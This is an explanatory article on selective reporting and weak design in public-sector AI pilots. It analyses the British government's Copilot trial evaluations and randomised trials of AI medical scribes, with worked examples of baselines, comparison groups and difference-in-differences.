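# Selective reporting in public-sector AI pilots and how to make pilots trustworthy

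## What a public-sector AI pilot is and where its results can be selected

A public-sector AI pilot is a limited trial of an AI tool, run to inform a decision on wider use, in a real service such as a school, a hospital or a benefits office. If the decision is yes, it is followed by a roll-out to most or all of the intended users. In *Whitehall and AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Government, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill reported that British government departments had tried out a tool that summarises ministers' papers, a chatbot for the government website and software that sorts the public's replies to consultations. They saw a need for a consistent measure of success, and could not tell who would evaluate the pilots or decide which to expand.

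Officials deciding whether to buy an AI system often know a pilot only from what its sponsors published. Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish or emphasise based on how favourable they are. It can influence a large purchase even when every published number is correct.

Governments ran pilots long before they had AI tools. In *Trying It Out*, a review for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) counted well over 100 policy pilots that were in progress or had ended within about five years. He wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for "rigorous early evaluations of a policy (or some of its elements)" that take place while the policy is still open to change. Some pilots did not meet this definition because ministers had already settled the policy. One minister told the review team of being invited to pick a pilot's label from a list of equally unsuitable ones.

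### Three purposes that need three designs

People run AI pilots for three reasons. They may want to check that the tool works technically, which includes staying online, keeping data private and producing accurate text. They may want to learn how staff use it and what training they need. Or they may want to estimate its effect, which is how much better or worse things went because of the tool. Jowell distinguished impact pilots, which estimate effects, from process pilots, which explore delivery, and urged departments to declare in advance which they were running. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, treats technical testing as separate from impact evaluation, which it can support but not replace.

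A pilot that serves one of these purposes well usually serves the others badly. To check accuracy, a team might ask subject experts to mark 500 sample lesson plans, but this wouldn't show whether teachers will use them. To learn how staff use a tool, it makes sense to start with enthusiasts, give them plenty of support and change the software every fortnight in response to complaints. Each of those choices makes an estimate of the tool's effect unreliable, because enthusiasts differ from typical users, the extra support probably won't continue in a national roll-out, and the software changes during the pilot. Estimating an effect requires a stable tool and enough typical users, and even then the team may learn that planning time fell without learning why.

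Sponsors tend to want a pilot to serve several purposes at once. Stefanie Ettelt, whose talk appears in the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's seminar report *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), studied three English health and care programmes and found four purposes mixed together: experimenting, starting implementation early, demonstrating the policy to others and learning to operate it. In one programme, the department moved from early implementation to measuring outcomes, which suddenly required a rigour that nobody had anticipated at the planning stage.

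Medical researchers use the word "pilot" more narrowly. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) defines a pilot trial as a small-scale run of all or part of a later, definitive trial. Even in health research, usage varies. *Pilot trials in physical activity journals* found that 55% of the self-described pilot trials it examined listed no aim about the feasibility of a later trial.

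### The basic terms, in one invented pilot

Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether an AI lesson-planning assistant saves teachers time, and can try it in 40 schools. Before the tool arrives, teachers in those schools spend an average of 7 hours a week on planning. This is the baseline, which is the level of an outcome before the tool, measured in the same way as afterwards. By spring, teachers with the tool spend 6 hours a week.

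The missing hour can't yet be attributed to the tool, because planning might have become quicker anyway, since by spring teachers can reuse earlier work. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same teachers without the tool. Nobody can observe it directly, so the ministry can only estimate it from a comparison group of people or sites without the tool. If the ministry draws lots to decide which 20 schools get the tool now and which 20 wait a year, it is running a randomised trial, and the two groups should on average differ only in whether they have the tool. The government guidance points out that software suits this design because the team controls who has access and when.

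Say planning time in the waiting schools falls from 7 hours to 6.4. The estimated effect is 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes a week. If the ministry named weekly planning time in advance as the one test of whether the tool worked, planning time is the primary outcome. To compare the result with studies that used other measures, an analyst divides the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely teachers' planning times vary. With an SD of 2 hours, the effect size is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 SD.

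### Seven steps, and a choice at each

The ministry could tilt this result by its choice of tool, before any school has heard of the pilot. It has three products on hand: the planner, a marking tool and one that drafts reports to parents. Staff already like the planner, so the ministry evaluates that one, and people later quote the result as evidence about AI in schools. *Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed just over 200 academics who had done commissioned research for the British government. When asked whether government was often prepared to risk research that might expose shortcomings, 49% disagreed and 31% agreed. Only 10% disagreed strongly, and the group interpreted the responses as a sign of caution more than rigging.

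Selection can also occur when users are recruited. The ministry invites schools to apply, and the 40 that do so have keen head teachers and working laptops. Drawing lots among them still gives a fair comparison, but only for keen schools. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, examined 68 English employment and welfare pilots and found that policy teams chose the sites, often after district managers had bid to take part. The sites did not represent the country, but he found no sign that the teams favoured districts likely to produce a good result. One academic in the LSE survey, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'*, said civil servants had replaced the whole case-study sample, which made people sympathetic to the policy more likely to feature.

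Pilots can easily miss the chance to collect a baseline, because a ministry can switch on software faster than an evaluator can prepare a survey. So in November the ministry asks teachers to recall how long they spent planning in September, and those who have come to like the assistant may overestimate that time.

The ministry uses self-reported time savings as its outcome, asking teachers how many minutes the tool saved them, and does not measure the quality of the lessons. A tool can save time without improving lessons. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant found time savings but no evidence of better productivity.

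Suppose a third of the teachers with access to an AI assistant have stopped using it by Christmas. The evaluator compares them with the teachers who kept using it, although those who continued probably had more to gain from the start. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) describes a similar case in the Empowering Young People Pilots, a voluntary scheme. The evaluators had collected data in separate control areas, but in their main analysis they drew the comparison group partly from young people in the pilot areas who had not taken up the offer. They put the results from the control areas, none of which were statistically significant, in an annex and did not discuss them in the executive summary.

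The ministry chooses when to publish, so it can let an encouraging early account circulate before it releases the full evaluation. This happened with Redbox, an AI tool that the UK Department for Business and Trade built for its own staff. In November 2024, Laing (2024) wrote of "promising early outcomes" in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025, but the department's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. Readers therefore had access to the early account for nearly two years before they could read the evaluation. The delay may have had an innocent cause, since a reorganisation had abolished the department in July 2026.

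Results can be selected for the last time in the announcement. The invented ministry's press office has two true figures, the one-hour fall in weekly planning time and the assistant's effect of 24 minutes. "Teachers with the assistant cut planning by an hour a week" is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the assistant saved the hour.

### Weak design and selective reporting

Some of these choices weaken the study itself, while others distort only how it is reported. Using a recalled baseline and no comparison group is weak design, because the ministry could not have found the true effect however honest it was. If the ministry knows that the effect is 24 minutes but announces an hour, it is reporting selectively, because it disclosed only part of what it found.

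A team can be open about a pilot's weak design. In a British cross-government trial of AI coding assistants, the evaluators acknowledged that they had not tracked individuals from one survey to the next, that savings on different tasks might overlap, and that users might have been over-optimistic. They still concluded that the findings "strongly suggest" the assistants are valuable, and Civil Service World reported the time saving in its headline, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Disclosing these limitations lets a careful reader discount the figure, but it does not supply the missing measurements. Similarly, requiring departments to publish everything would end selective reporting without fixing weak design.

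A weak design is hard to distinguish from selection of results when a sponsor prefers it because of what it is likely to show. One academic in the LSE survey said that officials had refused a comparison with a realistic control group, which left an answer "not worth having". In his doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, Vaganay found that pilots were significantly shorter when the government had committed to the reform, but that commitment had no significant effect on the choice of sites or the reporting of outcomes. Short pilots do not always favour the policy, though. Researchers told Jowell of rushed pilots that had wrongly suggested failure.

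Selective reporting takes five main forms. The simplest is non-publication, which creates publication bias in the published record when the missing studies are the unfavourable ones. Delayed publication has the same effect until the results appear, and by then a purchase may have gone through. In outcome switching, the evaluators report different outcomes from those they named in advance, without disclosing the change.

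Testing many subgroups can produce a favourable result by chance. If a tool has no effect and an analyst tests ten independent subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The analyst could then report that the tool works for newly qualified teachers, for example. The fifth form is a summary that is more positive than the findings, which may be the most effective form because busy people read the summary.

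Vaganay's study of outcome reporting shows how common some of these habits were before AI pilots existed. From 233 evaluations of British government pilots and experiments, he examined the 13 that found no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome, meaning that chance could easily have produced any difference they found. All 13 showed at least one sign of spin. Twelve used questionable subgroup analyses, seven had over-favourable summaries and three promoted or demoted outcomes. The summary of a restorative justice evaluation used the eleventh outcome in the results as its headline finding because it was the only one with a significant effect across all sites.

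Those counts need some care because Vaganay did the coding alone, and his subgroup test was strict enough to catch reports that he rated low-risk. He also counted tables with missing sample sizes, which may just be sloppiness. Without those two categories, nine of the 13 reports still show some sign of spin, but he chose reports of disappointing results, so the figure does not apply to pilots in general. He could not check for non-publication, and he could check for missing outcomes in only two cases, where he had obtained the government's original specification. One of these specifications, for a scheme to help disabled people into work, listed six outcomes. Two were absent from the final report and the other four had changed. Outsiders can rarely check for missing or changed outcomes without a dated public plan, which pre-registration provides.

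### Who gains from a good result

A minister who has championed a tool gains credit if the pilot succeeds and is embarrassed if it fails. Officials can use a success to argue for money. In the health programmes that Ettelt studied, the department assumed at the outset that the policies worked and wanted evidence to support its bid to the Treasury. The vendor gains a sale and a satisfied customer to show the next buyer. A head teacher who volunteered the school gains a reputation for innovation, and teachers who like the assistant get to keep it. Evaluators would like the next contract. A pilot can succeed for some of these people while failing for the service. A framework by the political scientists Marsh and McConnell, summarised by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), separates a policy's political success from its success in achieving its goals.

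There is clearer evidence that officials press researchers to change their reports than that this pressure alters the findings. Vaganay notes that officials had asked more than half of the academics in the LSE survey for significant changes to their drafts. But Page (2013), in *There is sufficient evidence to suggest Whitehall is leaning on researchers*, concluded that this pressure had little systematic effect on researchers' conclusions. Among the reports that the LSE group read, 62% of those by government's own researchers were positive, against 58% for consultants and 52% for academics, differences too small to rule out chance. The evidence that academics resisted pressure comes largely from their own accounts, which is a reason for some doubt.

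The published record can be skewed even if every report in it is accurate. Suppose 20 local authorities each pilot the lesson planner, and it actually saves no time. Each pilot is small, with a typical chance error of 20 minutes a week in either direction, so about three of the 20 will find a saving of more than 20 minutes by luck. If those three publish and the other 17 move on to other work because they see nothing worth announcing, the published pilots will show an average saving of about half an hour a week.

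## Time savings in three evaluations of one Copilot trial

In the last three months of 2024, twelve British government organisations gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Staff could ask it to draft an email, summarise a meeting or find a document. The Government Digital Service, which coordinated the trial, published the first results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two participating departments later evaluated their own users, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

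The three evaluations covered the same tool in nearly the same months, so most of the difference between their results comes from method. The Business and Trade evaluators warned against comparing their findings with those of other departments, since each had its own aims and methods. They were right about the headline numbers, but a buyer who reads "26 minutes" in one document and "19 minutes" in another will probably take the second as rough confirmation of the first, so it helps to know what each number measures.

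| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Responses | 7,115 (36%) | 300 usable diaries (32%) | 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%) |
| What staff reported | Time saved on an average day | Hours each task took, and hours it would have taken without Copilot | Time spent each day on eight routine tasks |
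| Calculation | Average of the midpoints of answer bands | Difference per task, adjusted for unused and extra work | Regression comparing users with non-users |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | 19 minutes a day |

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each answer with the middle of its band, except for the top band, which they counted as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, which the service converted to 13 working days a year.

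Capping the top band at 60 minutes lowers the average, since someone who saved two hours counts as saving one. The bottom band is more of a problem because people whom Copilot slowed down could not report lost time and had to give the same answer as people who noticed no difference. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving. If half of them had really lost 20 minutes a day, the average would fall by only about two minutes, to 24. The missing option therefore has little effect on the average by itself, but it leaves a department unable to tell whether Copilot slowed some people down, which it would want to know before buying a licence for everyone.

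The Australian government had included that option in its own Copilot trial, which ran from January to June 2024. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *survey questions*, respondents estimated the hours Copilot saved them per day on each of several activities, and could answer "Copilot has added time to this activity". The agency's *Key insights* reports that 7% of respondents chose this answer for preparing slides, 6% for data analysis and for coding, and 3% for summarising and for first drafts. The agency attributed the added time partly to the effort of checking Copilot's output. It wrote in its summary that up to 7% of participants had lost time, but 7% is the highest share for any single activity, and the share who lost time on at least one activity could be larger.

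The Australian scale jumped from zero to between half an hour and an hour, so someone who saved ten minutes a day on drafting had to report either nothing or at least 30 minutes. The Digital Transformation Agency reported savings of about an hour a day on summarising and another hour on first drafts. It called these figures a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day. The agency's *Appendix B* also acknowledges that participants had nominated themselves or been picked by their agencies. Of those who answered the opening survey, 73% were already optimistic about Copilot. That survey had 1,556 responses, and the final one had 831.

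A later survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), also let workers report losing time. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported an average 3.8% reduction in working time, equivalent to about 17 minutes a day in a 37-hour week. About half reported little or no change, and a small group said their work took longer.

Non-response affects the British figure more than the missing option does. Nearly 13,000 of the 20,000 licence holders did not answer the survey. If none of them saved time, the average across the whole trial would fall from 26 minutes a day to about 9 (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000).

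That assumption is too harsh, because usage records showed that about 80% of licence holders had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. But the respondents were unusual. Only 2% of them had never used the tool, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in any given month, so nearly all the inactive people must have been non-respondents. If the inactive people saved nothing, and every other non-respondent saved as much as the respondents did, the average would be about 21 minutes. So even if all 7,115 respondents estimated their savings perfectly, the trial-wide figure would probably be between 9 and 21 minutes. This range is approximate because the records covered only 14,500 users.

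The service left this uncertainty out of the executive summary, where it wrote that "trial participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day" and that results were consistent across professions. In the body of the report, it noted that users had estimated the savings themselves. But the limitations it listed in the closing discussion were uneven support, busy staff, the Christmas holidays and changes to the software, all of which might have held usage down. It did not include the response rate or the lack of a comparison group in that list, and it added that the listed factors had not changed the positive findings.

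In its own account, *ai data drop what happens when you give 20000 people copilot*, Microsoft called the exercise a "user perception study", a better description than the British government's "experiment". Microsoft also broke the savings down by job, from 11 minutes a day for tax workers to more than 35 for project delivery staff, a threefold range that is hard to reconcile with consistent results. But it attributed the savings to 20,000 workers, when only 7,115 had responded. Headline figures like these can accompany very large roll-outs. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that reported savings of 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*.

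### How well people judge the time they save

To estimate how much time a tool saved, a user has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people estimate time savings on short tasks such as arithmetic, spell-checking and summarising. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks and was randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot. People expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5.

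The participants were good at predicting how long they would take without AI, but they predicted 43.3 seconds with AI and took 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the entire task. Experience did not help either, since in a further study by the same team, people who had just used AI were more inclined than others to believe it would be faster for the next task.

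These were predictions about trivial tasks, whereas the civil servants were looking back on real work, so the size of the error may not carry over. But people can also be wrong in hindsight. In the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), software developers believed after finishing their tasks that AI had cut their time by 20%. It had actually slowed them down, by 19% according to Yu and colleagues. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant to any pilot that relies on users' estimates.

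One possible explanation is that people confuse ease with speed. In the timed study by Yu and colleagues, AI lowered participants' reported mental effort from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale but saved barely any time. A civil servant who finds writing minutes less tiring with Copilot may sincerely believe that it is also much quicker.

Users also had a reason to give generous estimates of the time they saved, because many wanted to keep Copilot. In the cross-government survey, 82% did not want to return to working without it. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its users in February 2025, a month before their licences were due to end, and 77% were extremely interested in an extension. The department's evaluators acknowledged that wanting to keep the tool might have influenced users' answers about time savings.

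### Unused output and unnecessary work

The Department for Business and Trade tried to measure Copilot use more directly. It asked its licence holders to keep a diary of every task for which they used Copilot during one week in November 2024 (or an adjacent week if they were away). For each task, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

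The last two questions matter because a tool can appear to save time on work that nobody needed. Suppose an official spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The apparent saving is an hour and a half. But if the official would never have made the image without Copilot, the tool has cost half an hour. The evaluators made this correction by counting the time spent on every unused or extra task as a loss. It changed some of the results a great deal, as the table shows with the largest changes first:

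| Task | Hours saved, unadjusted | After adjusting for unused output | After also adjusting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
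| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The saving on drafting hardly changes, presumably because officials have to write those documents anyway. Brainstorming had the largest raw saving of any task, but three-quarters of it disappears. The evaluators did not publish a daily total, but multiplying each task's average saving by the number of times the task appeared in the diaries gives a rough estimate. Across a five-day week, the saving per diary-keeper falls from about 56 minutes a day to about 24 after excluding work that people threw away or would not otherwise have done that week.

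The correction may sometimes go too far. It counts all the time spent on an extra task as a loss, even if the task was worth doing, such as adding a chart to make a briefing clearer. The diary question was also about "this week", so someone who would have done the task a week later could truthfully answer no. The adjusted figures are still much better than the raw ones for working out how many hours the tool frees up. The Government Digital Service did not adjust its 26 minutes in this way.

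The 24-minute figure still depends on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and it covers only those who returned a diary. If the other licence holders saved nothing, the average across all 1,000 licences would be about 7 minutes. Microsoft's dashboard showed that users took an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per working day and about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on a typical working day. With so little use, a large average saving would need each action to save a lot of time, which is possible for a meeting summary but less plausible for an email.

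The department had given about 70% of its licences to volunteers and 30% to staff drawn at random, but volunteers returned 82% of the diaries. The response rate was therefore roughly 35% for volunteers and 18% for the others. The evaluators noticed the imbalance but did not correct for it, because volunteers and non-volunteers who replied were about equally satisfied with Copilot. They did not report the same check for time savings, and comparing people who replied can't reveal much about those who didn't.

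To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A colleague then scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
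| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 07:30 | 07:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users were much faster at summarising reports, and their summaries were better. In Excel they were four and a half minutes slower and less accurate. They made slides in a little over half the time, but the slides were bad. Each comparison had at most three people on each side, so one strong Excel user could account for the whole Excel difference. The evaluators said readers should treat these results with caution.

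They were less cautious in their conclusion, where they wrote that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, "suggesting bias had small impacts on time saving findings". But earlier in the report they had said that the Excel and PowerPoint results conflicted with the diaries. Two matches out of four, among 11 people, can't show that self-reporting bias was small.

The wording on productivity also changed between the body of the report and its summary. In the body, the evaluators wrote that they "did not find robust evidence" that time savings "are leading to improved productivity". They added that this was not a key aim, so they had collected limited data on it. In the executive summary, they dropped "robust" and the explanation, and wrote that the evaluation had found no evidence of improved productivity. They also wrote there that colleagues without Copilot had noticed no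 improvement, a claim based on the views of six people. The report's introduction lists productivity as one of three themes, but the questions under that heading concern time savings and extra workload, not how much work people completed.

Civil Service World then put "no productivity improvement" in its headline. The evaluators had made a weaker claim, since they had barely looked for an improvement. The department's own summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), erred in the other direction. The post reports that Copilot did not save time on slides, images or scheduling, but leaves out both the productivity finding and the results of the observed tasks.

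### A comparison group without a baseline

The Department for Work and Pensions was the only one of the three to survey a large group of staff without Copilot. Its evaluators asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of a difference remains between people who are alike in other recorded ways. In simplified form:

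time on tasks = constant + *b* × (has Copilot) + effects of grade, age, job and so on + unexplained variation

Here *b* is the estimated effect of having Copilot. If users tend to hold more senior grades, and senior staff spend less time on these tasks, the regression can separate the effect of seniority from that of the tool. It can do this only for characteristics that the survey recorded accurately. It cannot correct for a supportive manager, a lighter workload or a habit of finishing things quickly. The evaluators acknowledged that such unmeasured differences might remain.

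Users and non-users differed most in their enthusiasm for AI. The department had given out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often to people nominated by a manager or colleague. The gap between the groups was 10 minutes before any adjustment, and 11 or 12 after the evaluators adjusted for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health. It rose to 19 when they also adjusted for interest in AI. They reasoned that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks to begin with, so a simple comparison understates Copilot's benefit.

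This could be right, but it depends on a measure taken too late. The evaluators asked people in February and March 2025 how interested they had been in Copilot when they first heard of it, and by then the users had been using it for months. An official who was lukewarm at first might have come to like the tool and now remember being keen from the start. The regression would compare her with non-users who really are keen and who, by the department's account, spend longer on their tasks. Some of the difference would then look like time saved by Copilot. A baseline survey in September 2024 would have avoided this by recording interest in AI and time spent on tasks before anyone had a licence.

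The evaluators chose their main model before collecting the data, so they did not pick the 19-minute version after seeing that it was larger. They also adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Both steps improve on the two earlier evaluations, although only pre-registration would let outsiders confirm that the model was chosen first.

A larger problem with the 19 minutes is that it is an average across the eight tasks, not a daily total. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes. Taken literally, that means Copilot saved each user more than two and a half hours a day. But when the department asked users directly how much time Copilot saved, only 30% said more than an hour a day, while 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than 30 minutes, and the rest reported no saving. Applying the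 Government Digital Service's midpoint method to those answers gives about 37 minutes.

Even the unadjusted gap of 10 minutes per task comes to 80 minutes a day, twice what users reported. One likely reason is that the tasks overlap. Someone writing an email may also be editing text and checking its grammar, and could count the same minutes three times. Another is that the two groups probably differed in ways that the regression missed. The evaluators described their regression estimates as generally more conservative than users' own reports, but that is true only if 19 minutes is treated as the saving for the whole day. The regression also uses self-reports, since both groups estimated their own time.

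Random allocation would have dealt with the differences between users and non-users, and researchers have used it in trials of AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes. Business and Trade drew about 300 staff at random to receive licences and could have compared them with the staff who were not drawn, but the evaluators never asked the second group to record their time. The result would have applied only to people who had not volunteered, and 300 may be too few to detect a small effect, but the evaluators would not have had to guess who was keen on AI.

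In its review of earlier evidence, the Department for Work and Pensions presented its comparison group as an improvement on the other two evaluations. It said the Business and Trade evaluation had found high satisfaction, time savings on text-based tasks and particular benefits for neurodiverse staff. It left out the finding on productivity, the tasks that took longer with Copilot, and the slower and less accurate Excel work. It also described the evaluation as based on user feedback and self-reported outcomes, and did not mention the observed tasks. The summary is only a few sentences long, and it also left out favourable results, including the benefits for non-native English speakers and the faster, better report summaries.

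### Time, quality and output

Copilot probably saved some people some time, mainly on written work. The similarity between the 26-minute and 19-minute figures doesn't strengthen the case, because one is a total and the other an average per task, and both rest on users' estimates. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a study of the same tool in 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot licences were randomly allocated among 7,137 workers, and the researchers measured the effect from software logs. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes a day. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms, but random allocation and automatic logs are less open to wishful thinking than a survey of users.

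The logs cover time in particular programs, so they do not show that the working day got shorter. The median worker with a licence used Copilot in only 39% of weeks. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but a department that buys licences for all its staff should expect something closer to the average for all licence holders, including those who seldom use the tool.

The evidence on quality is thin. At Work and Pensions, 73% of users thought their work had improved, and users rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. That gap barely changed when the evaluators adjusted for enthusiasm about AI, which makes it more credible, but both groups were still rating their own work. Of the three evaluations, only Business and Trade's used blind marking, and it found that Copilot users produced better summaries and emails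 but worse spreadsheets and slides. In the same department's diaries, 22% of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and another 11% were unsure whether they had. A satisfaction survey would not capture errors that users miss, and correcting those errors later would take someone else's time.

None of the three teams measured output, such as the number of briefings finished or letters answered, which would have been hard for many of the roles involved. Everyone in the Work and Pensions trial worked in a central office, not in a jobcentre, where evaluators could count completed cases. Of the participants in that trial who saved time, 89% said they used it for other work tasks. The Government Digital Service could not identify how people had spent the time they saved, and some interviewees at Business and Trade mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime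 walk.

Dillon and colleagues did count some outputs. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email threads as before and spent as long in meetings, and any increase in the documents they completed was not statistically significant. They had about an hour and a half more uninterrupted time away from email each week, but the researchers could not see what they achieved in that time.

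## Baselines and comparison groups in trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Medical-records software logs how long clinicians spend writing, so scribe researchers, unlike the Copilot evaluators, don't have to rely on users' estimates. But even perfect timings from before and after clinicians start using a scribe can't show how long the notes would have taken without it.

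A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how large the gap can be. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly divided 238 outpatient physicians into three groups. From November 2024 to January 2025, one group had a scribe called Nabla, one had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and one carried on as usual. The primary outcome was the change in writing time per note. (The team submitted the trial to a public registry only five weeks after it began, according to the dates listed by Syfrah (2025).)

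UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average writing time fell by 41 seconds in the group using Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. In the group without a scribe, it fell by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. This suggests that writing time in the Nabla group would have fallen by 18 seconds even without the scribe, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds of the drop. In a before-and-after study with no comparison group, all 41 seconds would have been attributed to the scribe.

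Writing time fell only 1.7% more among DAX Copilot users than in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. Because the comparison group's own time fell by about 7%, a before-and-after study of DAX would probably have reported a saving of about 8%, nearly all of which would have been spurious.

### Difference-in-differences

The subtraction in the Nabla example is called difference-in-differences. In words:

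effect = (change in the group with the tool) − (change in the comparison group)

In symbols, with T for the average in the group with the tool, C for the average in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

δ = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

For Nabla, in seconds, δ = (229 − 270) − (244 − 262) = −41 − (−18) = −23.

Measuring each group's change instead of its final level removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the 8 seconds by which the Nabla physicians started out slower. Subtracting the comparison group's change then removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as quieter clinics at Christmas. The resulting estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption called parallel trends. Random allocation makes this true on average. Without it, an evaluator has to argue for the assumption, usually by showing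 that the groups changed by similar amounts over several earlier periods, which takes more than one baseline measurement.

The UCLA team compared proportional changes in writing time. Nabla users' time fell to 84.8% of its starting level and the comparison group's fell to 93.1%. Dividing the first by the second gives a reduction of 8.9%, close to the trial's estimate of 9.5%, or about 23 seconds a note. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes. The confidence interval ran from 1.8% to 17.2%, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 5 seconds a note to more than 40. These averages include many notes written without Nabla, because physicians used it in only 29.5% of visits.

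### Other reasons why results improve

UCLA's comparison group may have sped up because clinics were quieter, or because physicians knew that researchers were timing their notes and so wrote shorter ones.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Any measurement combines a person's usual level with temporary luck, such as a bad fortnight. If a hospital offers a scribe to the clinicians with the worst scores, it will pick many who happened to be having a bad fortnight, and their next scores will tend to be better whatever the hospital does. If scores vary equally widely on both occasions:

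expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. In planning a trial at the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann (2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*) assumed that *r* was 0.65 for their well-being survey. If so, clinicians chosen because they scored one point above average for burnout should score about 0.35 points lower next time without any help. The scribe's entire effect in the trial was 0.44 points. Regression would not bias that result, because the trial randomized who got the scribe first, so any regression would affect every group alike.

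A similar pattern can appear when analysts look for the people who benefited most. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) reports that the physicians who saved the most time had already been spending relatively long on documentation. They may have had more time to save, but regression to the mean would also produce this result, so this evidence alone doesn't justify targeting AI scribes at the physicians who spend longest on documentation.

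*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* reports that one American institution offered a scribe to 14 volunteers and 51 randomly chosen clinicians. Thirteen of the volunteers (93%) adopted it, compared with 34 of the others (67%). Adopters had typically been finishing 79% of their records on the same day, compared with 94% among those who declined, so adopters had more room to improve. The institution then turned to volunteers for the next stage of the pilot, which made sense for getting licences used but meant that later results would describe keen users.

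The randomised trials also relied on willing participants, so their results apply to willing clinicians. The UCLA team recruited through referrals from leaders and department-wide emails, according to its preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, and the Wisconsin team required participants to be willing to use the technology. Surveying only the people who kept using a scribe narrows the group further. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a European study with no comparison group, acknowledges this limitation.

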